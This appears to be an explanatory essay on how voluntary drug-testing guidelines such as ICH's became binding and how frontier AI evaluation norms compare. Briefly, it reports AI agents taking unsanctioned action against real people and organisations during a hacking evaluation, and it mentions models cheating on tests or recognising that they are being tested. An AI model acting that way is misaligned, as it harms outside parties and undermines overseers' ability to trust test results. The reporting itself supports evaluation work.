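# How voluntary technical guidelines become binding rules: drug testing and AI evaluation

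## Voluntary guidelines, binding rules and the two cases compared

Soft law consists of written norms, such as guidelines, codes and commitments, that carry no legal penalty of their own. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that courts and agencies can enforce. Many soft-law norms stay voluntary. Others harden, meaning they become binding in law or in practice, because a legislature adopts them or because ignoring them becomes too expensive.

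Drug-testing guidelines are a well-documented case of voluntary guidelines becoming binding rules. Drug regulators and drug companies have written them together since 1990 through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which has no power to make law. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, the European Union or Japan now plans its tests around them from the start. Norms for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are much newer. Developers and some government institutes test what a model can do before its release, mostly with methods they choose themselves, and lawmakers have started to refer to such tests.

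### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a norm counts as hard or soft is a matter of degree. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separated three scales on which a rule can be more or less law-like:

- *Obligation*: how far the parties have accepted a legal duty, so that whoever breaks the rule faces the claims, procedures and remedies of law.
- *Precision*: how clearly the text fixes the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
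- *Delegation*: how much authority third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, hold to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes and perhaps add further rules.

The three scales of obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. American antitrust law is binding but vague, and the courts have supplied the detail over time. In this scheme, hard law scores high on all three scales, or at least on obligation and delegation, and soft law covers the many weaker combinations. Abbott and colleagues put technical standards among the rules with low obligation, high precision and low delegation. Such rules suit coordination problems, in which each party gains by doing what the others do and cares less about which practice they all adopt.

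The ICH guideline on stability testing, Q1A, fits that description. ICH adopted it in 1993 and revised it in 2003. It covers how companies test how long a medicine keeps on the shelf. A company stores samples from at least three batches for a minimum of twelve months at 25°C and 60 per cent relative humidity (or at a slightly warmer setting), and stores others for six months at 40°C and 75 per cent. It measures at intervals whether the product has degraded. Everyone has a stake in using the same temperature, even though hardly anyone has a stake in whether it is 25 degrees or 24.

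A comparable starting point for AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted around the time of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

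| Scale | ICH stability guideline | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published it with a notice that it binds neither the agency nor the public | Low. The companies made a voluntary pledge |
| Precision | High. Batches, temperatures, humidity and months are all in the text | Low. Each company picks its own tests and thresholds |
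| Delegation | Low within ICH, which has no court or inspectors. National regulators apply the text under their own laws | Low. No outside body rules on whether a company kept its word |

The two texts differ mainly in precision. Laboratories that follow the stability guideline will run nearly the same test, and an inspector can check the storage records, whereas two AI developers can both honour the Seoul commitments with different tests and ideas of what counts as a severe risk. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are scarce, the interpreters of vague norms are mostly "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern".

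This scheme's three scales describe features of a rule and deliberately leave out its effects, including whether anyone complies. That omission matters a good deal for medicines. By these scales the stability guideline has been soft since 1993, but a separate and entirely hard law lets the FDA refuse a drug application that lacks adequate stability data. Describing that kind of force takes a second scale.

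### Four degrees of bindingness

The second scale runs from free choice to legal text, and a norm's position on it depends on what happens to someone who ignores the norm.

1. *Followed by choice.* A company that ignores the norm loses some reputation at most. The Seoul commitments began here.
2. *Needed in practice to reach a market.* No law mentions the norm, but an authority or a large customer expects it, and whoever departs from it has to justify the departure and risks delay or refusal. The stability guideline has this standing in the United States. Federal regulations require a written stability programme but give no temperatures, and reviewers look for the ICH conditions.
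3. *Named in a reference clause.* A reference clause is a provision of law that tells people to follow, or take account of, a guideline kept outside the law. The EU's regulation on clinical trials has one for good clinical practice (GCP), the ICH standard for running trials on people.
4. *Written out in the law itself.* A legislature or ministry copies the substance of the norm into a statute or regulation, and a breach of the norm becomes a breach of the law. Japan's health ministry did this with much of the same GCP guideline in 1997.

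GCP therefore has a different standing in the EU than in Japan. How binding a norm is depends on the country. Contracts can also make a norm binding, as a reference clause does. Abbott and colleagues mention the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment, which become legally binding when the Bank incorporates them in its loan agreements.

The boundary between guidelines that are followed by choice and those that are needed in practice is the hardest to find, because no text marks it. The evidence has to come from what happened to applicants who did not follow a guideline, and those cases are often recorded only in confidential correspondence between a company and a regulator.

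Norms can become more binding, stay as they are or become less binding. The international rules on the ozone layer hardened within two years, from a general convention in 1985 to the detailed Montreal Protocol in 1987. The degree of legalization in the whaling regime stayed roughly constant, and the rules on exchange rates softened when countries gave up fixed rates. Abbott and colleagues give all three examples but take no position on whether legalization tends to grow. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, add that soft law can be an alternative or a complement to hard law, but can also work against it when actors who dislike a binding rule promote a non-binding text to weaken it. A voluntary code may thus be a first step towards legislation or a way of preventing it, and its wording alone will rarely show which.

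### From the laboratory to approval

A medicine reaches the market when a public authority permits a company to sell it for a given use. The authority judges whether the product is safe enough, whether it works (its efficacy), and whether the company can make it to a consistent quality. Dagron (2012), in *Global harmonization through public-private partnership*, describes these criteria as universal today.

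The company does nearly all of the testing itself and pays for it. It begins with tests on cells and animals to learn how the body absorbs the substance and at what dose it becomes toxic. Safety studies at this stage follow good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of quality rules for how laboratories plan, record and archive their work. The company then asks permission to give the substance to people. In the United States, it files an application with the FDA and may start after thirty days unless the agency objects.

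Trials on people usually come in three phases. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to some tens of volunteers, often healthy ones, mainly to study dose and side effects. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it helps with the disease and at which dose. Phase 3 can include several thousand patients. Investigators typically assign them at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the drug. Work on manufacturing and shelf life continues during the trials.

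The company submits all of this in one dossier. In the United States, the FDA decides whether to approve the medicine. For most new medicines in the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a scientific opinion and the European Commission decides. In Japan, the health ministry decides after a specialised agency reviews the application. Regulators can ask for more data, inspect the trial sites or reject the application. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the authority can withdraw its approval.

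### Thalidomide and the laws of 1962 and 1965

Compulsory approval of this kind is fairly recent. Dagron recounts that until the middle of the twentieth century, companies had to do no more than notify an agency of most drugs they sold, and nobody had tested the majority of them for quality, safety and efficacy. The United States went further than most countries in 1938, when a new law required manufacturers to submit new drugs to the FDA before selling them, but a manufacturer could go ahead if the agency did not act within sixty days.

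Thalidomide showed how little this protected patients. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it damaged the foetus. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects worldwide at more than ten thousand. Many of the children had shortened or missing arms and legs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's safety evidence was closer to anecdote than to clinical data. But the company had already given it to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), and about 20,000 Americans took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA links the drug to seventeen births of deformed infants in the country.

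Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later. Manufacturers now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not object. The FDA had 180 days to decide. Manufacturers also had to prove that the drug worked through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and to obtain the informed consent of the people in them. Other provisions covered factory inspections, advertising and the reporting of serious side effects.

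The thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, but the law's most far-reaching change concerned effectiveness. The American safety review, weak as it was, had kept the drug from general sale. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, chiefly about high prices and extravagant advertising claims. Public anger over thalidomide then got his bill passed, with new safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. The law also ordered a review of the drugs that the FDA had approved on safety alone. By the end of that review, the FDA had judged roughly a third of the new drugs from 1938 to 1962 to be ineffective.

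In Europe, the European Economic Community's *Council Directive 65/65/EEC* (1965) barred companies from selling a proprietary medicine in a member state without authorisation. Applicants had to show therapeutic effect, safety in normal use and pharmaceutical quality. The directive's stated purpose was to protect public health, but it was also a trade measure. Differences between national rules hindered the common market, and the Council planned to remove them gradually, starting with those that harmed trade most. The EU is now replacing the rules that developed from the directive. The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It will apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

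Drug guidelines get most of their force from compulsory approval. Binding phrases such as "adequate and well-controlled" are vague and leave much to the regulator's judgment. Companies want to know what the regulator will accept before they start years of trials. Guidelines make the requirements more precise without changing the law.

### ICH and the problem of repeated tests

Because each country built its own approval system, standards of sufficient evidence differed. A company that wanted to sell a drug in several markets had to apply separately in each, and often to repeat similar tests, including clinical trials on the local population. According to Dagron, this led to high costs for companies and governments, delayed new drugs, and kept some out of certain markets altogether. The European Community had begun to harmonise its members' rules in the 1980s, and a wider plan took shape at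 a conference of drug regulators that the World Health Organization (WHO) held in Paris in 1989. ICH was founded in April 1990 at a meeting in Brussels hosted, according to the EMA, by the European industry association. Its founders were the regulators of the European Community, the United States and Japan and the associations of research-based drug companies from the same three regions, with the WHO among the observers. Experts from regulators and industry draft the guidelines, but since a reform in 2015 only regulators have voted on adopting them. In its thirtieth-anniversary publication, ICH says it aims to prevent needless duplication of clinical trials and reduce unnecessary animal testing, and counts nearly 70 guidelines. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*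 (2026).

ICH harmonised the evidence, but each regulator still decides whether to approve a drug. The FDA can refuse one that the European Commission has approved on the same data. But regulators have also lost some freedom. They adopt the guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Dagron illustrates the consequence with Mediator, a diabetes drug that French doctors also prescribed as an appetite suppressant. France banned it in 2009, and a year later the French drug agency estimated that its side effects had killed 500 to 2,000 patients over thirty years. French ministers promised stricter approval criteria. Dagron doubts that this was still entirely in their power, because it had become extremely difficult for a single country to change criteria that so many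 others shared.

### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. In a test of hacking ability, for example, the testers put a program with a known security flaw on an isolated computer, together with a file that contains a secret string of characters. They instruct the model to find the flaw and use it to read the file. The model succeeds if it returns the right string, so no one needs to judge the quality of its answer. The testers repeat this with dozens of programs of rising difficulty, allow several attempts at each, and report the share that the model solved. A high score is fairly clear evidence of ability, but a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers gave it poor tools and instructions.

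Developers run most such tests on their own models. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run others, as do two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, which have tested models under agreements with the developers. Several developers have published frameworks that connect the results to release. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the protections the company must have in place before it releases a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied its framework in this way in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out through testing that its model Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with stricter filters on its answers and tighter security against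 theft than it had used before.

In that case Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and made the decision. A drug company also tests its own product, but it uses methods that several regulators have agreed on, and somebody else decides whether the results are good enough.

### The question in testable form

Which steps of the drug path have AI evaluation norms taken by December 2026, and which have they not? Each step leaves traces that a reader can look for:

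- *A common text.* Have authorities and developers from several countries adopted one description of how to run a given test, as exact as the storage conditions for medicines?
- *Validation.* Is there evidence, from before the test became a requirement, that it measures what people use it to decide?
- *Entry into law.* Does a statute or regulation name the text in a reference clause, or write its content out?
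- *Force without legislation.* Has a developer that skipped the test, or ran it in its own way, lost a sale, a market or several months?
- *Acceptance abroad.* Does an authority in one country rely on a test that someone ran in another, without asking for it again?

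## How experts write and agree on a common guideline

Before a lawmaker can cite a common guideline or a regulator can hold a company to it, competing firms and several governments have to agree on its wording. ICH has reached such agreement more than 70 times. Once it has chosen a topic and formed a group of experts, it follows the same formal five-step procedure every time.

### Choosing the topic and the experts

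Any ICH member or observer may propose a topic, according to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017), a copy of ICH's own introduction to its work. Each project starts from a concept paper, a short summary of the proposal, and some also need a business plan. The Assembly, where ICH's members meet twice a year, decides which proposals to take up. It took up four in Madrid in May 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025). One is about how regulators can use real-world evidence, meaning data from outside conventional trials, to judge whether a medicine works. Another is about when makers of biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, need to run a trial comparing their product with the original. The Assembly postponed setting the starting dates.

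An expert working group drawn from the regulators and industry associations writes the guideline. The Management Committee, a smaller body than the Assembly, must first endorse the project, according to *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)* by EUPATI, a European training programme for patients. The group then appoints a rapporteur, either an industry delegate or a regulator, to lead the drafting.

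A single ICH member can rely on several organisations. The European Commission is the EU's member, and the EMA finds suitable experts in the national drug agencies. The EMA's main scientific committee, which includes every member state, approves the work at stages from topic selection to final adoption. This account comes from *ICH guideline development and legal standing of ICH E6 in the EU* (Lindström, 2025). Lindström is a Commission official and chaired the ICH Assembly at the time.

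### The five steps

1. *Consensus in the working group.* The experts draft and redraft a technical document until all of them agree, industry's experts included. They then sign a sheet to confirm it, according to LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*.
2. *Draft guideline.* This step has two halves, as RAPS sets out. In Step 2a, the Assembly confirms from the group's report that there is enough scientific consensus to go on. In Step 2b, the regulators adopt the text as a draft guideline. Between the two halves, a joint product of regulators and companies becomes a document of the regulators alone.
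3. *Public consultation.* Each regulator publishes the draft and collects comments under its own local procedure. Most comments arrive through industry associations, as ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes, and people outside the ICH regions can send them too. The working group goes through the comments with industry's experts still taking part. A rapporteur from industry hands over to a regulator at this stage.
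4. *Adoption.* The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final text. Industry does not sign, because the guideline is formally a regulatory document.
5. *Implementation.* Each regulator brings the guideline into its own system by whatever legal means it uses.

ICH recently repeated this procedure for its stability guideline, merging Q1A and its other older stability texts into a single guideline called Q1. The Assembly endorsed the draft in April 2025. The final version appeared on 26 November 2026 with several changes, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, and regulators can now implement it. Consultation and revision took about nineteen months, even though ICH had thirty years of experience with the subject.

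The guideline on good clinical practice, E6, took much longer, about nine years from the plan to the finished set. ICH announced in 2017 that it would revise its guidelines on trials, and it revised a more general one, E8, first. The Assembly adopted the third revision of E6 in January 2025, and an annex on trials that draw on a wider range of data followed in 2026 (RAPS, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*).

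### What consensus means, and what changed in 2015

Lindström explains that the final text is often a compromise because ICH's working groups look for wording that everyone can accept. If they reach no consensus, the regulatory members decide. Industry therefore helps write every sentence but cannot veto the result. This probably makes agreement easier to reach, because industry experts who hold out for a different test risk having regulators settle the text without their consent, while regulators who overrule companies too readily risk requiring a test that laboratories cannot run.

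Regulators gained this position in stages. *ICH Guidelines Q S E M* (2021), a set of teaching slides from an Indian pharmacy school, describes the older procedure. All six of ICH's founding bodies, including those representing industry, signed the draft before consultation, which normally lasted six months. Even under this procedure, only the regulators' experts signed the revised text. They did so if both sides of the working group were satisfied with the outcome, then sent the text to the Steering Committee, ICH's governing body at the time, for adoption.

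In October 2015, ICH became a non-profit legal entity under Swiss law, as IFPMA, the international federation of drug manufacturers, notes in *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*. The Assembly and the Management Committee replaced the Steering Committee. Under the present rules, only regulators adopt both the draft and the final text, so industry's formal approval now ends at Step 2a. The reform changed the working groups less. Company experts still sit on them, and most of the wording is written there.

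### What members undertake

The reform also opened ICH to more countries. It had 23 members and 38 observers in November 2024 and now has 25 and 43. The two new members are the drug regulators of Nigeria and South Africa. Observers can follow the work but cannot vote. IFPMA may attend the Assembly and the Management Committee, but it has no vote either.

To join ICH, a regulator must already have implemented at least three guidelines, among other criteria listed by SBE News (2025) in its report on Nigeria's admission. The three are Q1 on stability, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on good clinical practice. ICH then expects its regulatory members to implement the other guidelines too, and it monitors their progress, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2024). ICH cannot force a member that falls behind to comply, but a regulator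 that wants its peers to take it seriously has reason to do so.

### The International Network's first document

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing AI evaluation has to an ICH guideline. The Network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members first tested one open model together in a trial to compare their methods. After talks in San Diego in late 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

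The members agreed in two rounds. In February 2026, they published the practices for automated evaluations on which they agreed and the questions on which they did not, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NIST is the American standards institute to which CAISI belongs. Fuller guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul with industry leaders and civil society organisations.

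The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer, that use tests somebody else has built. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers. Often the software is itself a language model. The Network takes the evaluator through the work in order:

- Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
- Choose existing tests that measure this, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard and that the questions have not leaked into the model's training data.
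- Fix the procedure, including how to word the questions, how many attempts to allow and how to grade the answers, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.
- Start with small runs, keep complete logs, and report the uncertainty of the results.
- Read the logs for signs that the model cheated, misread its instructions or recognised that it was in a test.

The most exact instruction concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. An evaluator who tunes the prompts on the questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, just as a student who practised on the actual exam paper would score too high. The Network therefore tells evaluators to split the questions into three separate sets: a handful, typically two to five, for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent kept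 unseen for the final score. A footnote adds that these percentages are only a rule of thumb.

Most of the other advice is looser and leaves choices to evaluators, who should consider, justify and record them. Two laboratories could follow every line and still use different questions, settings and numbers of attempts. The text is much more precise than the Seoul commitments but much less precise than the stability guideline.

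### What the Network left out

The Network's first common text excludes more kinds of test than it covers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of agents, which are models that use tools to complete long tasks. It also does not cover building a new test or interpreting the results. A hacking test in which the model must read a secret file is an agent test, so the tests that matter most to decisions about dangerous abilities fall largely outside the text. The Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST, METR and the research institute RAND for the rest.

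The Network made this choice because it wanted to help new evaluators first, and they will probably start with automated tests. But the tests that went wrong in 2026 were agent tests. By the end of September, AISI had disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. The Network had left some matters to others, including how to isolate the test environment.

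Some questions remained open even within the chosen subject. The Network does not know whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. There is also no established way to measure whether a model recognises a test when its answers do not mention it.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that individual members have published on related points. The French institute recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and running light tests first. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil the test. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products rather than models alone. ICH would treat papers like these, each by a single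 institute, as material for a working group. The Network's next common text should deal with agents.

### Other authors of AI testing norms

The Network's text draws heavily on AI 800-2, a NIST publication on automated evaluation. It cites AI 800-2 in nearly every section and takes its three design principles from there: keep results comparable, make the test resemble real use, and control the cost. In July 2026 the Network cited the initial public draft, which NIST had released for comment. The two texts use different names for one central practice, which NIST calls performance optimisation and the Network calls capability elicitation.

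AISI set out a broader plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, three weeks after the prime minister promised the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI thinks capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. It wants to work with developers and others on better practices, which "could later inform formal technical standards". It is not seeking to mandate anything, and could not do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power even to make companies share their models.

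In the same statement, AISI names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner. This appears to be CAISI under a new name. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the American government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Developers write their own norms through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers the tests that the Network left out, which show whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mount serious cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The Forum presents the report as a snapshot of emerging industry practice, not a description of any one company's method. In an earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the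 Forum conceded that the measurement of AI safety was still relatively immature.

Formal standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies made up of national delegations. They run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) credits the committee with standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but finds that standards for measuring and testing AI needed more work. The paper also describes the committee's weaknesses. SC 42 works slowly and cannot set its own agenda, only respond to its members' proposals. Most of its standards are behind a paywall, whereas ICH's guidelines are free.

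### The procedures compared

| | ICH | International Network | ISO/IEC committee on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room | Experts from regulators and industry associations | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU | National delegations |
| Who has the last word | The regulators | The members jointly | The delegations, with equal votes |
| Public consultation | Yes, by each regulator under its own procedure | None described in the document | Through the national standards bodies |
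| Duty to implement | Expected of regulatory members, and three guidelines are a condition of entry | None | None, unless a law refers to the standard |
| Revision | A standing procedure with no fixed interval | No date set, but further documents planned | Typically every five years |

The difference with the largest consequences is in the second row. ICH's regulators decide on the guideline and later decide on the drugs, so a company that reads a guideline is reading the expectations of the people who will judge its dossier. Most of the Network's members judge nothing. They can publish good advice on testing, but a developer that ignores it does not meet them again at a later stage with power to refuse its product. The EU is the main exception, since its AI Office can ask a provider for information, require safety measures and even remove a model from the market. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues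 (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, set out these powers in a RAND working paper. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

Governments and companies also write AI guidance separately, whereas regulators and companies write ICH guidelines together. Government institutes write common advice on general testing, and companies write about tests for dangerous abilities through the Forum. They meet at conferences, and AISI hopes to work with developers on its new practices, but there is no joint working group whose members must all sign a draft before it can move on. Separate drafting keeps companies from controlling the governments' text. But that text gives the least guidance on the tests companies have the most experience with, and the two sides have not had to reach a compromise.

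The last row may be harder to fix than it looks. ICH has separate procedures for revising guidelines, maintaining them and answering questions of interpretation, and it uses them when somebody sees a need. The stability testing guideline could go unrevised from 2003 to 2026 because medicines still degrade in the same way. But several generations of AI models come out in five years, the usual interval for reviewing an ISO standard. Paskov and colleagues argue that a standard nobody keeps adapting could do harm by holding back better methods.

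### Proposals for the institutes, with and without China

Before the Network first met, several researchers had suggested what the institutes should write. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wanted members to work towards consensus on some safety practices, particularly developers' safety frameworks. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommended in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that members settle on objectives, deliverables and timelines. The Network has since produced a deliverable on a narrower and less contentious subject than those frameworks.

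Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. It would sit within the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the AI Act created. Its standards would aim at four qualities. A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw such as too few questions, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and portable if different institutions can run it on their own equipment. The first three qualities later became requirements in the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. Unlike in an ICH working group, companies would not help draft the standards. Paskov and colleagues instead ask them to make commitments that would help the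 taskforce succeed.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three possible groupings of countries. It rates each for responsiveness (whether it can keep up with the technology), legitimacy (whether the countries and groups concerned accept it) and expertise.

The first grouping consists of the eleven governments, counting the EU, that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit in 2024. They are politically close and have most of the institutes, so the paper rates them high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. It suggests that they work on safety thresholds. The second grouping includes the United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories. The paper rates it medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise, and suggests work that builds trust without requiring shared values, such as plans for responding to incidents. The third is as broad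 as SC 42 and has high legitimacy but low speed and expertise. The paper suggests it for standards that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The three groupings could operate at the same time, with the institutes active in each.

The Network that formed is close to the first grouping. Its members are the Seoul signatories plus Kenya, but without Germany and Italy, which the EU covers. No Chinese body belongs to it, although its members already test Chinese models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

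Chinese and Western experts do write together in other settings. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were the lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, for a group that met in Singapore in May. The steering committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. This was a broader group than the Network's, and it included people from industry. But everyone spoke as an individual, so their agreement doesn't commit any government or company.

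ICH began with three regions and later expanded, with China's drug regulator joining in 2017. Latecomers have to implement guidelines they did not help write, starting with the three required for entry. They accept this because they gain access to large markets and a vote on later guidelines. The Network can offer newcomers a seat but not access to a market.

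## How a test method is shown to work before it is required

A working group can agree on a bad test method. Agreement sets how laboratories measure something, but most of the evidence that a test is valid comes from outside the drafting process. ICH's *E14 Q&As (R3)* (2015) acknowledges that the organisation's process works better for setting policy once the science is more or less clear, and is generally not well suited to validating new technology.

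For two guidelines, one on drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm and the other on drugs that might cause cancer, the evidence came from studies. In each case, companies and regulators had an expensive test, suspected that a cheaper method would be enough, and ran a study to find out.

### The withdrawals behind guideline E14

In the autumn of 1989, doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, described a heart rhythm called torsade de pointes in a patient who had taken terfenadine, an allergy drug. The rhythm is a very fast heartbeat that can turn into ventricular fibrillation and kill. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* treats the case as a landmark. Until then, doctors had seen torsade de pointes mostly in patients starting certain heart drugs.

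More cases followed with other drugs. *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias* lists the allergy drugs terfenadine and astemizole, the antibiotic grepafloxacin, the stomach drug cisapride and the antipsychotic sertindole. All five were withdrawn or restricted because of deaths from arrhythmia.

Ordinary drug development had missed the problem. Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, recounts that cardiologists read heart tracings during terfenadine's trials and saw no effect. Counting cases after approval did not work well either. The systematic review *Cardiovascular safety profile of 5-HT4 agonists developed for gastrointestinal disorders* reports that early data on more than 23,000 patients made cisapride look remarkably safe. A later study of almost 37,000 patients in Britain and Canada found no clear excess of serious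 rhythm disorders, but its confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 9.8, so the data were consistent with the drug protecting patients or multiplying their risk almost tenfold. Cisapride left the market worldwide in 2000.

A harm this rare calls for a stand-in that a small study can measure. Regulators chose the QT interval.

### The ten-millisecond rule

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line with a sharp spike at each beat, followed by a lower bump called the T wave. The QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave, while the muscle of the main chambers discharges and recharges. A drug that slows the recharging lengthens the interval and makes torsade de pointes more likely. The interval also changes with heart rate, so analysts correct for this and call the result QTc. A common correction, Fridericia's, divides the QT interval by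 the cube root of the time between two beats in seconds.

ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as guideline E14, describes the standard test, the thorough QT study. The company gives healthy volunteers the new drug, if possible in doses that produce a much higher exposure than it expects in patients. For comparison, it gives them or other volunteers a placebo and a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds (ms). The positive control shows whether the study can detect a lengthening of that size. If it can't, finding no lengthening with the new drug is not evidence that the drug has no effect on the interval.

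The decision rule works as follows. At each time *t* after the dose, the researchers take the average change in QTc on the drug and subtract the average change on placebo. Call the difference d(t). They then add an allowance for chance, which gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. In a large enough sample this is

U(t) = d(t) + 1.645 × SE(t)

where SE(t) is the standard error, which shrinks as the study gets larger or the measurements steadier. The study is negative if U(t) stays below 10 ms at every time point, and positive otherwise.

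Suppose the largest average effect is 5 ms. With a standard error of 2 ms, the upper limit is 8.3 ms and the drug passes. With a standard error of 4 ms, the limit is 11.6 ms and the drug fails, although the measured effect is the same. Greater uncertainty raises the limit, so a small or careless study makes it harder for the drug to pass.

A company can still develop a drug after a positive result, but it should take many more ECGs from patients in later trials. The rule is meant to detect true effects above about 5 ms. ICH chose that level because drugs with smaller average effects did not appear to cause torsade de pointes, though the evidence for this was fairly thin. In the same guideline, ICH called the QT interval an "imperfect biomarker" and left open whether the raw or the corrected interval mattered more. The original E14 test therefore became a standard requirement before anyone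 had shown that 10 ms separates dangerous drugs from safe ones. Each study used a positive control to check its sensitivity, but no part of the test checked the limit against deaths.

The record since then is good but hard to interpret. The FDA's *Finding a Better Test for Predicting the Risk Drugs Pose* counts about 450 thorough QT studies since 2005, which cost companies more than $1 billion, and no new drug withdrawn over this arrhythmia. A good test would produce that record, but so would an excessively strict one if companies gave up every drug with a positive result, including harmless ones. The FDA doubts that the test flags only drugs with a true risk, because some drugs that lengthen the interval also act on other heart-cell channels in ways that steady the rhythm. The agency has since led work on a laboratory method that measures a drug's effect on each type of channel.

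### Six drugs with known effects

The thorough QT study uses data inefficiently because it tests each time point separately and so needs enough volunteers for every one. The alternative is to use all the measurements at once by relating the effect to the concentration of the drug in the blood. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a straight line, effect = a + b × concentration, predicts the effect at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach, and compares the upper confidence limit of that prediction with the same 10 ms. Early trials, in which small groups take rising doses, already produce this kind of data if the investigators record good ECGs.

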